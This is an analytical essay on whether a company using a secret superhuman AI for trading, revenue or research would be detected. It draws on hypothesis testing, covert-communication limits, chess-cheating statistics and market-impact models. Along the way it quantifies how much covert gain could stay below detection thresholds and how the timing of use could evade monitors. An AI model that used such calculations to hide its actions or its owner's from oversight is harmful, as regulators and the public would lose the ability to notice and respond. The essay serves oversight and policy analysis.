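# Whether using a secret superhuman AI would give a company away

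## The argument that a hidden AI cannot be used unnoticed

The exposure argument is that a company with a secret AI far better than anything publicly known could not use it to get ahead for long without outsiders finding out. The reasoning is that any gain would have to show up somewhere, as unusual trading profits, revenue, products, patents or research, and a gain large enough to matter would be large enough for somebody to notice.

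Governments, investors and rivals judge an AI company largely by what it releases and publishes. If the exposure argument is right, this is fairly safe, because a company much stronger than it looks would soon reveal itself. Otherwise, a company could use a hidden AI to build up money, influence or a technical lead before anyone able to object knew the AI existed.

A fishing harbor can illustrate the problem. A skipper finds a shoal that no other crew knows about. The shoal represents a *hidden capability*, an ability of a company's AI that people outside the company do not know exists. Fishing there is *exploitation*, which means using the hidden capability to gain money, knowledge, influence or a technical lead. Keeping the shoal secret but never fishing there is *idle concealment*. The other crews know that a boat of that size lands about 400 kilograms on an ordinary day and 500 on a good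 one. That is the *baseline*, what observers would expect without the secret. A catch of 480 kilograms would look like a good day, but two tonnes would be an *anomaly*, an output too far from the baseline to pass as ordinary variation. Even then, the other crews could only guess at the reason, because a new net or fish bought from another boat could explain the same catch. *Attribution* means tracing the anomaly to its true cause, perhaps by following the skipper out one morning. The *covert gain* is whatever extra the skipper took from the shoal before the others noticed an anomaly.

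### The five premises

Written out in full, the exposure argument runs as follows:

1. A hidden capability gives its owner power only through use.
2. Use changes the company's outputs.
3. People outside the company can see the change.
4. Those people will identify a hidden AI as the cause.
5. They will do so in time to matter, before the company has taken most of what it wanted.

The conclusion is that no company can gain much from a hidden capability before others find out and respond. The first premise is meant to rule out the reply that a company might be powerful merely by having the AI. The other four are steps leading from use to timely discovery, and all of them must hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, exploitation would lead to timely discovery about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80 percent figure is invented for illustration.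 At the same odds, a company that used its AI in three unrelated ways would be caught in at least one of them about 79 percent of the time. The argument tends to leave out that the company can choose how to use its AI, and so can limit itself to the single use least likely to lead to timely discovery.

Each premise can fail in its own way, and the later sections take them up accordingly.

| Premise | How it could fail | Where the test comes |
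|---|---|---|
| Power comes only from use | A secret held in reserve may be worth something unused | When to use a secret, and what it is worth unused |
| Use changes outputs | The AI's work may go into research that never leaves the building | Using the AI only to build better AI |
| Outsiders can see the change | The gain may fit inside normal ups and downs, or fall where nobody keeps accounts | How much can be hidden in ordinary variation; How much could be taken from financial markets; Revenue and products that look too good; Scientific results, patents and silence; Influence and intrusion, which never appear in the accounts |
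| Outsiders identify the cause | A duller explanation may satisfy them | From an anomaly to an explanation and a response |
| They do so in time | The right explanation may come after the lead is too large to undo | From an anomaly to an explanation and a response |

### Who expects exposure and who expects secrecy

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI and business, has made statements that support both sides. In September 2024 he said that traders would be the first to notice a superhuman AI. In March 2026, in a post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he wrote that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from one, and that the first lab to have one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could." Trading would make more money than charging customers for access.

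The two remarks are compatible because the earlier one is about observers and the later one is about the owner's motives. A lab may well try to keep quiet and still get caught by traders. Neither remark indicates how much money the lab would make before then. That amount, the covert gain, is also limited because large orders move prices against the trader who places them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, expects that a company could keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for a while. He defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to lengthen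 that gap, even while they use the system to automate their own research and build stronger ones, because they would fear public backlash, harder racing by competitors, and a government shutdown. However, he adds that a company could hardly hide an AGI if training it meant learning continuously from millions of customers.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. He says its leaders hid it from Congress, which they feared would cut off the money, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. This complicates the argument that using a secret AI would expose the company, because observers can have very different interests. A foreign intelligence service that works out what a company has built may have good reason to stay silent, leaving the public and most of the government unaware. Kokotajlo also expects the company to tell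 the White House about the AI, so that a later whistleblower would look like a traitor.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) is an essay about using a hidden AI to drive an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon pass human ability in every field of interest. It calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning." Most of its argument is about keeping people quiet. A company could hand much of its research to AI workers, which it can monitor completely and whose memories it can erase, so only a small group of humans would need to know.

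The essay describes a researcher who posts online that the intelligence explosion has begun and that the company's AI can massively speed up research. Readers have seen many such posts and would probably take this one for hype, so even a true public explanation from an insider might not persuade anyone. One reader of the essay replied that a whistleblower would need evidence that is harder to dismiss, such as logs of the AI doing research on its own or enough internal correspondence. That seems right, and outsiders would also struggle to persuade people because they would have neither.

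In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that without rules for internal deployment, a company could accumulate power undetected. They expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and some perhaps only there. They also argue that companies may gradually reduce outside releases to gain on competitors. Stix and colleagues use "internal deployment" for systems available only to the developer. Here the term covers any use of a model inside the company that built it, even if the company later releases the model, because its use could still be secret in the months before release.

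Of these statements, only Mollick's from 2024 relies on the argument that a hidden AI cannot be used unnoticed. The others are more about why a company would want secrecy and how it might control its staff than about how much an outsider could infer from the company's results.

### Existence, level and use

A company can keep three different secrets about an AI: that it exists, how capable it is, and what the company uses it for. Outsiders may know that the model exists without knowing how capable it is or how the company uses it. Mollick and Kokotajlo both described a breakthrough whose existence would be secret. In 2025, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* still started from the observation that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones.

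Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The companies had not hidden everything these models can do, since unreleased models had already produced celebrated mathematical proofs.

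So outsiders know that stronger models exist, but they can't be sure they have heard of all of them, because news of a model confined to one small team might never reach a reporter. Mills also wrote that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so the superhuman AI in the exposure argument would be more capable than anything either company was reported to have. Researchers disagree about how soon a company might build one. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) hosted on November 27, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. The other guest, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent.

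Outsiders know much less about how capable a company's internal AI is. The best public evidence concerns Anthropic, and it exists because the company let evaluators in. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses a chart published by the nonprofit evaluator METR to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one. From late February to late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on the chart's capability index. This could understate a secret lead, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it and leaves out anything a smaller group had earlier.

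People with access to a company's internal data can still disagree about what it shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold the company used.

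A dispute over one number illustrates the third secret, use. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with what METR had read in private. There, the company's central estimate was just below two, with a remark that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it left readers with a lower figure in mind than the company's own estimate, and nothing Anthropic had sold or published would have corrected them.

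Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's. This makes less of the company's work secret, but some of it stays hidden from the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to METR, much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways anyway. An observer who sees only the company's products and accounts has far less to go on than METR had.

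The gap in ability between internal and public models may well grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives two reasons. When progress speeds up, the same delay between internal use and release produces a larger gap. The delay should also lengthen, because a release requires safeguards, interfaces, legal work and training for tasks that the company's own research does not need, and this work slows the research. Patel proposes a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes something similar. Under such a rule, outsiders would learn how capable a research model is by trying it, and would have less need to infer this from the company's results.

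For now, then, the question is less whether a company has a stronger model than how capable that model is and how the company uses it. This affects the exposure argument in two opposite ways. Observers who already know about the model will think of AI sooner when they see something odd, which helps with attribution. But the known model also provides cover. If the company has a startlingly good quarter or publishes an unexpected result, outsiders can attribute it to the AI they have heard about, at the level of capability they already assume, and look no further.

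### Other ways for the secret to get out

A company could hide every dollar and every discovery it got from an AI and still fail to keep the AI secret. Staff might talk. In November 2026, the public learned about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI largely because more than two dozen people talked to a reporter. The computing and electricity that a large project needs are also hard to hide, and satellite images already show data centers under construction. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists both problems among the common objections to its own thesis, and treats them as reasons to think a secret project less likely, but none as decisive. Both could reveal a project whether or not the exposure argument is sound. The sections that follow examine outputs, such as the money and discoveries a company gets from an AI.

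## How much can be hidden in ordinary variation

Observers who see only a company's outputs must first decide whether a good result is unusual. Revenue, profits and discoveries rise and fall for many reasons, and a company could hide a gain within that variation, much as the skipper could land 480 kilograms and call it a good day. With a few assumptions, we can calculate roughly how large a gain could be hidden this way.

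### Noticing as a statistical test

An observer trying to detect a hidden AI is in effect running a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the company has no hidden AI and its results are the baseline plus ordinary variation. The observer picks a threshold and treats any result above it as an anomaly. A false alarm occurs when an honest company crosses the threshold, and a missed detection occurs when a company exploiting a hidden AI stays below it. Lowering the threshold catches more exploitation but also causes more false alarms.

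Thresholds are usually given in standard deviations. The standard deviation (σ) measures the typical size of ordinary variation, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the baseline. If the variation follows a bell curve, an honest result reaches z = 2 about 1 time in 44, z = 3 about 1 in 741, z = 4 about 1 in 31,574, and z = 5 about 1 in 3.5 million.

These odds apply to one result that the observer chose in advance. Someone who follows 5,000 companies makes 20,000 quarterly comparisons a year and should expect about 27 results beyond z = 3 by chance alone. Statisticians call this the look-elsewhere effect.

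### Why a startling result is weak evidence

Bayes' rule tells an observer how far a result should change their mind. In its odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of a hidden AI before the result came in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a result with a hidden AI divided by its probability without one.

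Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 10,000 companies has a hidden superhuman AI and is certain to produce a result at z = 3 or above. Another 200 have a brilliant product or manager and a 25 percent chance of such a result. Fifty are falsifying their accounts and have a 20 percent chance. The remaining 9,749 can do so only by luck, with a 1 in 741 chance. On average, 50 of these results come from a brilliant product or manager, 13 from luck, 10 from fraud, and one from the hidden AI. The likelihood ratio is about 137, but the prior odds were 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are only 1 to 73. An observer who attributed such a result to a hidden AI would be wrong about 99 percent of the time.

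Requiring z = 5 would exclude almost all lucky results, but it would improve the odds only to 1 to 60 if skill and fraud could still produce results that extreme.

One in 10,000 is surely too low for the leading AI companies, since outsiders already know that they have stronger models than they have released. If the chance that such a company is hiding a far more capable model is 1 in 20, the odds are 1 to 19. If the company also had one chance in four of getting the same result from the models outsiders know about, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 4, so the odds rise to at most 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

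### The limit on a steady gain

An observer can learn more by adding up many results. Suppose honest results vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of σ in each period, independently of other periods. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total over T periods has a variance of Tσ² and a standard deviation of σ√T. The standard deviation grows more slowly than T because good and bad periods partly cancel.

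A company that takes a steady covert gain of g per period adds gT to the total. If observers react when the total is z standard deviations above the baseline, the gain stays below notice only while

gT < zσ√T.

If σ is $100 million a month and z is 3, the limit after 12 months is 3 × $100 million × √12, or about $1.04 billion. After 48 months it is about $2.08 billion. The company can hide only twice the gain in four times as long, so the amount it can safely take each month falls from $87 million to $43 million.

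The same formula gives the time a company has at each rate of gain, which is (zσ/g)².

| Covert gain per month | Months until the total reaches the limit | Total by then |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1 | $300 million |
| $150 million | 4 | $600 million |
| $75 million | 16 | $1.2 billion |
| $37.5 million | 64 | $2.4 billion |

A slower company ends up with more, but it has to wait years for it, and a rival may build the same AI in the meantime.

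A company whose gain is exactly at the limit has about an even chance of crossing the threshold, because its honest results are as likely to be above the baseline as below it. To reduce that chance to 1 in 44, the company would have to keep its gain two standard deviations below the threshold, at about $346 million over the first year. Since it knows its own honest results, it could hide a larger gain by taking more in bad months and less in good ones, but never having a bad month may itself look odd.

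### The square-root law of covert communication

Engineers have proved a very similar limit for radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) considered a sender who wants to message a receiver without a warden noticing the transmission. The warden hears random background noise and runs a hypothesis test on it, with a false-alarm probability α and a missed-detection probability β. Blind guessing gives α + β = 1, so the sender tries to keep the sum very close to 1.

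Bash and colleagues proved that in n uses of the channel the sender can covertly and reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √n. The sender must share a secret with the receiver beforehand and know a minimum for the noise at the warden's end. If the sender tries to transmit a number of bits that grows faster than √n, then as n grows either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

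*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives a shorter derivation, similar to the one for covert gain. If the noise has power σ², its total over n uses of the channel averages σ²n, and chance moves that total up or down by an amount proportional to σ²√n. To stay hidden, the sender's total power must be no larger than this chance variation. The noise corresponds to ordinary variation in a company's results, and the sender's power to covert gain.

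The sender's power per use must therefore shrink as 1/√n, just as the company's monthly gain must shrink as 1/√T. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) has the same 1/√n scaling for a warden who has all physically obtainable information about timing, noise and calibration. But Bash and colleagues note that a sender can transmit more if the warden doesn't know when the message might come and has to monitor a much longer stretch. Outsiders watching a company would usually have this problem, because they wouldn't know which month the exploitation began.

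### When observers do not know the baseline

The square-root limit depends on observers knowing what to expect. In radio, the hidden total can grow in proportion to n if the noise power fluctuates unpredictably, because observers then lack what Bash and colleagues call "a constant baseline of noise."

Suppose observers can't tell whether a company's honest baseline is $1 billion a month or $1.05 billion. The company can take $50 million a month for as long as the doubt lasts. If δ is the uncertainty per period, the limit becomes

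δT + zσ√T.

With the earlier figures for σ and z, this is about $1.64 billion after 12 months and $4.48 billion after 48. Over long periods the δT term dominates, so the total grows roughly in proportion to time.

Uncertainty about σ matters less than uncertainty about the baseline. In radio, the variance of the noise is its power, so a warden who doesn't know the variance doesn't know the baseline either. With a company, observers can know the baseline without knowing σ. If they think σ might be $200 million instead of $100 million, they have to tolerate deviations twice as large, but the limit on how much can be hidden still grows only with √T.

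Even an uncertain baseline can hide only so much. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that a sender can transmit secretly at a steady rate with a low risk of detection, but that this rate falls to zero as the tolerated risk falls to zero. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that any quiet period lets an observer measure the noise accurately and then recognize a transmission. It studies how interference from a jammer could restore the sender's advantage. For a company, the quiet period is the record from before it had the AI, so ten years of steady accounts would give observers a good baseline.

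A company can also replace ordinary activity instead of adding to it, which a radio sender usually can't do. Steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking objects such as images, works by replacing part of the object. Bash and colleagues report that a good enough statistical model of the original then lets the sender hide information at a steady rate. A company could let the AI do work that its staff used to do, and report the revenue everyone expected. This would free staff time and money, and the gain would stay hidden as long as the company used that time and money where outsiders can't see.

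### How much real companies vary

How well observers can know a company's baseline depends partly on how much companies normally vary. In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues extended 1996 work by Stanley and colleagues, studying the yearly growth of all publicly traded manufacturing companies in the United States from 1974 to 1993. They found that the spread of growth rates shrinks as companies get larger, roughly as sales to the power −0.2. If one company is ten times larger than another, the spread of its growth rate is about 37 percent smaller, but the spread in dollars is about six times larger. A large company can therefore hide more money, although the amount is a smaller share of its sales.

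Amaral and colleagues also found that the distribution of growth rates is tent-shaped, with a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. On such a curve, an honest company reaches z = 3 about 1 year in 139 and z = 5 about 1 year in 2,400, compared with 1 in 741 and 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve. The real tails were somewhat fatter than the tent shape predicts. *The Growth of Business Firms* describes them with a power law in which the probability density falls with the cube of the growth rate. If such tails continued forever, σ would be infinite. Observers who want few false alarms must therefore set higher thresholds than the bell curve suggests, especially when they have only a year or two of data.

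Productivity varies widely as well. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. In China and India, the average ratio is above 5 to 1. A company that gets twice as much out of its staff and equipment as a competitor does would therefore not stand out for that alone, though a sudden jump from the bottom of its industry to the top would be harder to explain.

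These differences tend to last from one year to the next. When economists predict a producer's productivity from the previous year's, the coefficient is about 0.6 to 0.8. The square-root limit depends on good and bad periods being independent. If a company's results persisted to that degree, good years would bunch together, and over long spans the standard deviation of the total would be two to three times σ√T. The gain it could hide would grow by the same factor.

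Productivity is the part of a company's output that economists can't explain by the inputs they measure, and Syverson calls it "a measure of our ignorance." It includes the effects of any inputs they fail to measure, such as better workers or equipment. It would also include the work of a hidden AI, mixed in with everything else that makes some companies more productive than others.

A fast-growing AI company is harder to predict than these manufacturers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). An outsider would have predicted about $28 billion for the third quarter by assuming the same percentage growth, or about $18.3 billion by assuming the same increase in dollars. These two simple baselines are almost $10 billion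 apart. The actual figure was $17 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

The company's own forecast was also well below the actual figure. It told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). A run rate is a projection of annual revenue that companies typically calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). Axios put the actual run rate at $65 billion. The difference is about $1.25 billion a month, which is more than the covert gain for the whole first year in the worked example.

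Profits were no easier to predict. Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The actual profit was $974 million. In the third quarter the company lost $567 million, which Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes to the cost of short-term computing.

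Nothing in these figures points to a hidden AI, and enthusiastic customers and expensive computing are enough to explain them. But figures like these put a company much closer to the unknown-baseline case than to the square-root law, at least for total revenue and profit. Its earlier record is a poor substitute for a quiet period because the company was much smaller then. As growth slows and quarterly accounts accumulate, observers should get better at telling what is normal. The square-root law probably fits narrower activities better, such as a trading desk with a long record, although the orders of uninformed traders also provide cover there.

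### Computer cheating at chess

Chess provides a real test of this theory, because players have for years cheated by secretly consulting engines, programs that play far better than any human, during games. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that the online platform Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, designed the detection method that the international chess federation, FIDE, uses. He describes its two stages in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (2025). The first is a quick screening that counts how often a player chose the engine's preferred move and measures how much worse the other moves were, then compares both with what is normal for the player's rating. Honest players choose the engine's preferred move about 39 percent of the time at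 a rating of 1400 and 61 percent at 2800.

The second stage, the full test, examines the positions the player actually faced, since in some of them anyone would find the best move. A model estimates the probability p that an honest player of that rating would choose the engine's move in each position. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the resulting score as

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(sum of p(1 − p)).

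If an honest player's probability p of matching the engine were 0.5 on each of 100 moves, they would match it 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Sixty-five matches would give z = 3, and 75 would give z = 5. Over 400 moves the standard deviation is 10, so a cheat trying to stay under z = 3 could add almost 30 matches instead of almost 15. Quadrupling the number of moves only doubles the help a cheat can hide, as in the square-root law.

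Regan treats z = 2.5 as the minimum for supporting other evidence, and z = 5 as the level at which statistics might be enough alone. The bar is this high because Bayes' rule takes into account how rare cheating is. In Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), a score of z = 4 corresponds to odds of about 30,000 to 1 against chance. He estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person. Dividing by 10,000 leaves odds of only 3 to 1, which he considers insufficient. Online, where he puts the rate at 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, the same score gives at least 300 to 1. If z = 4 is too weak to establish something that one player in 10,000 does, observers would need a good deal more evidence to conclude that a company had an AI nobody had heard of.

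Independent evidence makes cheating much easier to detect. Two unrelated scores of 3.5, one from the quality of a player's moves and one from the player's clicks and timing, combine to 7/√2, or about 4.95. A company that used its AI in two unrelated ways would run the same risk if anyone combined the two anomalies.

False alarms occur. FIDE events produce close to 100,000 player results a year, so Regan expects a few honest players to look extraordinary. In 2023 his screening gave the equivalent of z = 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only 4 out of 9. That November, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura's 45.5 points from 46 online games were too improbable to be honest. Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats a rare result as proof of guilt. Chess.com found no cheating in nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's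 games, and a Bayesian analysis put the probability that he had not cheated at about 99.6 percent.

A normal score doesn't prove that a player was honest either. When tournament organizers asked Regan to examine Hans Niemann's play in 2022, he found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating, but TIME notes that he was not exonerating Niemann.

Turk and Polson simulated matches of 40 games, with 40 moves analyzed in each, in which a cheat took engine moves right after the hardest positions. Their test had essentially no power to detect cheats who used five or fewer engine moves per game. It caught 15 percent of those who used eight, 79 percent of those who used 12, and all of those who used 20. Organizers can run the test after every game without causing extra false alarms, and in a related simulation it flagged none of 400 honest players.

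A cheat can evade Regan's score completely by choosing when to take help. Turk and Polson took simulated honest games and rearranged the moves so that the best ones fell on the hardest positions. The number of matches stayed the same, so the score stayed at −1.05. Their own test, which uses the order of the moves, caught 61 percent of these cheats over 40 games. It did poorly against a cheat who took a little help on every move, but a simple count of matches caught that kind easily. A test combining both methods did well against both kinds of cheat.

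A cheat needs help on far fewer than five moves in a game. Keren set an engine to the level of a 1500-rated player and had it play White against an equal opponent, with a much stronger engine choosing a limited number of White's moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without help, White averaged about 0.51. Help on one well-chosen move raised this to 0.71, and help on two raised it to 0.82, while help on five moves picked at random gave only 0.585. Humans waste more of their advantages than engines do, so Keren suggests 0.63 as a more realistic average for a human with one assisted move.

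The square-root law limits how far a company's outputs can depart from the baseline, but not how much each departure is worth, which is a problem for the exposure argument. A company that asked its AI about two or three decisions a year, such as which research direction to drop, might gain a lot and leave almost no statistical trace in its day-to-day work.

The gain may still appear in the final results. If a cheat scored 0.71 per game instead of 0.51, their total score would be three standard deviations too high after about 60 games. At the more realistic 0.63, it would take about 160. But the cheat's rating would rise during those games, and so would their expected score, so they would come to look like a player who had improved. Young players who improve honestly pose the same difficulty. During the pandemic, their official ratings were frozen while they kept getting better, and Regan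 had to estimate their true strength before he could judge their games. A fast-growing company is more like these young players than like a veteran whose rating has barely moved in ten years.

Chess detectives also have copies of the engines, so they can compare a suspect's moves with those a superhuman player would have made. Nobody outside the company could make the same comparison with a hidden AI.

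## How much could be taken from financial markets

A trader with superhuman help could make money quickly, possibly within days. Mollick's claim that markets would be the easiest place to make money fast seems plausible, because a trader needs no customers, factory or product launch. However, every buyer needs a seller, and large orders move the price against the trader who places them. This effect, called *market impact*, limits what even a perfect forecaster can earn.

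### Kyle's model of an informed trader

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of this problem in 1985. In its simplest version, an asset trades once. An informed trader knows its true value, v, which everyone else will learn afterward. Noise traders, such as a pension fund that needs cash, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. A market maker sets the price and fills all the orders but sees only their total, so a large total could come from the informed trader or from noise traders.

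Before trading starts, the market maker expects the asset to be worth p0, and σv is the standard deviation of its true value around that figure. The noise traders' combined order averages zero shares, with a standard deviation of σu. Both follow bell curves. If the informed trader orders x shares and the noise traders order u, the market maker sees y = x + u and sets the price

p = p0 + λy.

Here λ is the number of dollars by which one extra share moves the price. Noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects to pay p0 + λx per share and to make a profit of

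x(v − p0) − λx².

The first term is what the trader would earn if the price stood still, and the second is the cost of market impact. The profit is largest at x = (v − p0)/(2λ), where the trader has pushed the expected price halfway to the true value. Buying more would add more to the impact cost than to the earnings.

The market maker knows that an informed trader would reason this way. Competition from other market makers forces the price to equal the best estimate of v given the total order, which makes λ the slope of a regression of v on y. Only one value of λ is consistent with both the trader's choice and the market maker's:

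λ = σv/(2σu).

The informed trader then orders x = (σu/σv)(v − p0), and the expected profit, averaged over the asset's possible values, is σvσu/2.

If a stock is priced at $100, with σv = $2 and σu = 1 million shares, each million shares of net buying moves the price by $1. An AI that knows the stock is worth $103 should buy 1.5 million shares, expecting to pay $101.50 per share and make $2.25 million. Buying 3 million shares would push the expected price to $103 and leave no profit. Averaged over good and bad opportunities, the AI makes $1 million per round.

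That $1 million comes from the noise traders, because the market maker breaks even on average. The noise traders' orders also hide the informed trader's. If noise trading fell by half, the market maker would treat any given order as twice as informative and move the price twice as far, and the informed trader's profit would fall by half. With no noise traders, the first order would expose the informed trader. A better AI can give the trader more information that others lack, which raises σv in the formula, but it can't make noise traders such as pension funds trade more.

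Kyle also let the informed trader spread orders over time. When trading is continuous, the trader's expected profit doubles to σvσu, or $2 million in the example, and the price reaches the true value only at the end.

If a second trader learned the same thing in the one-round version, the two would compete, and each would expect to make about $471,000 instead of $1 million. An AI company that sold access to its forecasts would therefore make them less valuable, which gives it a reason for secrecy apart from concerns about regulators or public opinion.

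### How far large orders move prices

Kyle's model makes impact proportional to the size of an order. Real markets follow a curve. When a trader splits a large order into pieces and executes them over hours or days, the price moves on average by about

Yσ√(Q/V),

where σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily trading volume and Y is a constant close to 1. Traders call this the square-root law of market impact. It resembles the square-root limit on covert gain only in its shape.

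Researchers long disagreed about whether the exponent was one half for every stock. In 2024 Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa reported a survey of every account that traded any liquid stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They found an exponent of one half, within statistical error, for individual stocks and for individual traders. Skill in executing orders might lower the cost, but it doesn't seem to change the shape of the curve.

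The law can be used to work out the best size for a trade. Suppose a stock has a volatility of 2 percent and a volume of $1 billion a day, Y is 1, and an AI knows that the price will rise by a fraction α. Early pieces of the order cost less than later ones, so the average cost of impact is two-thirds of the final price move. The profit is

Q(α − ⅔σ√(Q/V)).

It is largest when Q = V(α/σ)², and the trader then keeps a third of α on every dollar.

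| Price rise the AI foresees | Best order | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percent | $15.6 million | $13,000 |
| 0.5 percent | $62.5 million | $104,000 |
| 1 percent | $250 million | $833,000 |

Doubling the foreseen rise multiplies the profit by eight, which favors an AI with a few strong predictions over one with many weak ones. But in the last row the AI buys a quarter of a day's volume. There is less evidence for the law at that size, and other traders would probably notice. The calculation also leaves out the cost of selling afterward.

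### A rough yearly ceiling

Kyle's formula gives a first guess at the total that could be taken from American stocks. More than $500 billion of stock trades on a typical day. Suppose prices move by 2 percent a day and the net orders of uninformed traders have a standard deviation of 5 percent of each stock's volume. The 5 percent is invented, since nobody can observe it directly. An AI that knew every stock's next move perfectly would make ½ × 2 percent × $25 billion, or $250 million a day, about $62 billion a year.

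No AI could know every move, because much of what drives prices hasn't happened yet when it has to trade. If the AI could predict a tenth of the variance in daily moves, its profit would be √0.1, or about 32%, of what it would make by knowing every move, which comes to about $20 billion. Trading bonds, currencies and commodities would add to this, and the profit would be lower if there were less uninformed trading.

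The revenue of the largest trading firms is a check that doesn't depend on guesses about noise traders. Sen (2026) covers the largest trading desks, Institutional Investor covers the hedge fund TCI, and Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) covers the whole industry.

| Firm or group | 2025 total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | Trading revenue, including gains on private stakes |
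| JPMorgan Chase | $35.8 billion | Trading revenue |
| TCI | $18.9 billion | Gains for investors, the largest by any hedge fund in one year |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | Trading revenue |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | Trading revenue |
| All non-bank trading firms | $114 billion | Revenue |
| Banks | $260.7 billion | Trading revenue |

Non-bank trading firms took in a little over $100 billion in a year, and together with the banks they took in about $375 billion. Neither total matches an estimate of about $200 billion a year for the trading industry that has circulated online. A secret forecaster could win only part of either total. Hedgeweek counts $84.3 billion of the non-bank total as proprietary trading and investment, in which firms risk their own capital, and $30.2 billion as market-making. Banks earn much of their trading income by arranging complicated trades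 for institutions.

Hedge funds made $543 billion for their investors in 2025, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*. Holding stocks through a rising market would have earned some of that without any foresight.

These figures suggest that one company trading as much as it could might make a maximum of perhaps $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Jane Street reached the upper end with 3,500 employees, decades of experience, and gains on its stakes in start-ups, including Anthropic. The maximum may also be rising. 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) reported that Citadel Securities had more than $15 billion in net trading revenue in the first nine months of 2026, already above its total for 2025. A company trying to avoid attention would have to make much less, and $5 billion to $10 billion a year seems a reasonable guess.

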